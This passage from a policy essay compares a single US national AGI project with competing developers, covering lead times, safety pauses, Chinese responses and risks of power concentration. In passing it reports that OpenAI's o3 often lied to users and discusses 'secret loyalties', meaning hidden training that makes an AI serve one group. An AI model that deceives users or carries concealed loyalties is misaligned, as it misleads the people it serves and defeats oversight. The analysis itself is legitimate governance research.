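Carlsmith calculates that if methods keep improving at their past rate, a rival with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would still catch up in a little over two years, and a rival with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half.

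### How a national project could come about

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* in War on the Rocks.

The government might not have to buy any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. By taking most of the chips, the government could effectively prevent leading-edge training outside its own project. Whether it could do this without the approval of Congress or the courts is disputed.

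The United States had no single national project in the autumn of 2026. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that the Force has no statutory authority. Amodei and Altman have both asked for more government involvement, but neither mentions nationalisation, as Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) notes. Some who do call for nationalisation have aims other than a safety lead. For example, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take the technology out of the hands of "oligarchs".

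### The safety case

In most of the race models, developers take more care when they have fewer close rivals. A single national project would have no domestic rival, so one decision could slow all leading American development. It could also assign far more people and computing power to safety than any one company can, and it would need to solve each safety problem only once.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a later halt would be simpler if there were fewer developers to coordinate. A project that concluded its own strategy was too dangerous could also switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt.

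Security is another argument for a single project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularise the idea of a government project in 2024. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he argues for strict security because American safety efforts will matter very little if a rival steals the finished model.

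Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds these benefits smaller than they look. Teams inside a single project can still race one another. Regulation could reduce racing between companies without merging them, and the government could help several companies improve their security. Competing companies also have reasons to expose each other's faults and to publish safety research.

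However, I would not rely much on customers to reward safety. In *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded in August 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that people kept using OpenAI's o3 even though it often lied to them, because it was the best reasoning model available.

### Whether the project would use its lead for safety

A longer lead lowers risk only if the project is willing to use it to slow down, and the commission proposed a programme to race. Forethought warns that if a government centralises development to beat China, slowing down at the crucial time may be politically harder, even with a larger lead. The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent. It began partly out of fear of a German bomb, yet it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, when the war with Japan still gave it a purpose.

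In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the example of a government that estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the government holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, the government goes ahead. A longer lead could change that decision. If China had only a 5% chance of finishing in the coming year, the government could spend the year on safety and then decide again.

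Rules written in advance could make such a pause more likely. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting both technical staff and leaders call an emergency halt, and requiring the project to show that each new stage is safe before starting it. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve the training of new models. She takes no position on whether a central project is a good idea.

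### How foreign rivals might respond

If Chinese developers responded by pooling their computing power, they could recover about eight of the 11 months that the American project gained. Forethought thinks China would also try harder to steal the project's models, and might slow the project by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, an American lead long enough to be useful for safety would also be long enough to provoke a Chinese attack. China could keep pace if it were able to steal the project's work. Otherwise it would have reason to attack before the project finished, and a single large site is an easier target than several companies. China might hold back if it thought it could still win, but the race would then be so close that the Americans would have no time left for safety.

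The danger depends on how much military power the first superintelligence would bring. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear forces, many of which are not connected to networks. If they are right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to race.

An international project would include the foreign rival. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines such a collaboration between governments but presents most of the work as unfinished. Carlsmith sees a major obstacle in that the leading country would have to share its most valuable methods with an adversary, giving up much of its lead even if the project later broke down.

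### Concentrated power

Merging the companies would remove the experts at rival developers, who are best placed to notice wrongdoing. Forethought is particularly worried about secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes an AI serve one person or group. These would probably be easier to install undetected in a single project. The project would also have no competitive need to sell its best models, so its leaders might be able to do far more with AI than everyone else could.

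Whoever captured a single national project would control all the leading systems. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, making a coup far more likely to succeed.

Private companies are not very accountable either. War on the Rocks points out that nobody elected the heads of AI companies, whereas Congress can impeach a president and officers can refuse an unlawful order. But an AI project could make such refusals less likely by replacing the people who might refuse. Katzke and Futerman therefore want AI systems to follow constitutional principles that override their operators' instructions.

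A project could be split so that no part of it held all the power. In one version that Forethought considers, the central body only trains and tests the basic models, and private companies adapt them and sell access. But the government could reverse these limits, since they would only be policy. Strong competitors, by contrast, constrain a company whatever its policy is. Forethought knows of no design that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks, and its tentative best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good.

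Mowshowitz is less willing to treat several developers as the safe choice. With one powerful developer, some people can decide to go slowly or keep parts of life free of AI, but those people hold enormous power. With many developers, competition pushes each to hand more decisions to AI, and nobody can stop. "None of these decisions are good," he says. He thinks people tend to reject the danger they understand best and overlook the other.

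### Comparison with a common rule

Carlsmith prefers domestic regulation in which companies keep competing but must convince a neutral body that their next step is safe. This regulator could order a company to stop without owning the most powerful systems, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Rival countries would find such a body much harder to set up, because each would expect the inspectors to pass its secrets to the other.

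In August, a common rule would have given Anthropic and OpenAI the same 4.4-month lead over foreign rivals as a merger would have. Only pooling their resources could have lengthened that lead. The case for a single project over a common rule therefore depends largely on how valuable the extra months would be and on whether a government could enforce the rule.

Hypothetical risk levels show how either option can be better. These examples assume that loss of control over AI and a seizure of power by people are independent dangers.

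| Arrangement | Loss of control | Seizure of power | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers race | 30% | 5% | 34% |
| Several developers under an effective common rule | 18% | 5% | 22% |
| One project that uses its lead for safety | 15% | 15% | 28% |
| One project that races | 30% | 15% | 41% |

The single project is better than an open race only if there is at least a 55% chance that it will use its lead for safety. Even if it were certain to do so, trying for a common rule would be better if the rule had slightly more than an even chance of working. But if good design could limit the project's risk of a seizure of power to 5%, a project that used its lead would be the safest of the four options, with a risk of 19%.

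The starting risk matters as much. If several racing developers had only a 9% chance of losing control, a single project that eliminated this danger would still be worse than the race, because concentrating power would add 10 points of risk. Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which helps explain why they lean against centralisation. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's much higher estimates has more reason to favour a single project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the two dangers may also be linked, since evidence that AI is easy to control would make human misuse of it more likely.

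Both arrangements need a competent government. Forethought expects that a government that could run an accountable project could probably also regulate several companies well, so a country is unlikely to have to choose between an excellent project and hopeless regulation. I would start with the common rule for this reason, and because it is easier to undo. A government that finds the rule too weak can still pool the companies' computing power, though it will have lost some time. Once it has merged their staff, models and chips, it would struggle to re-create independent competitors, especially if the people running the project objected.
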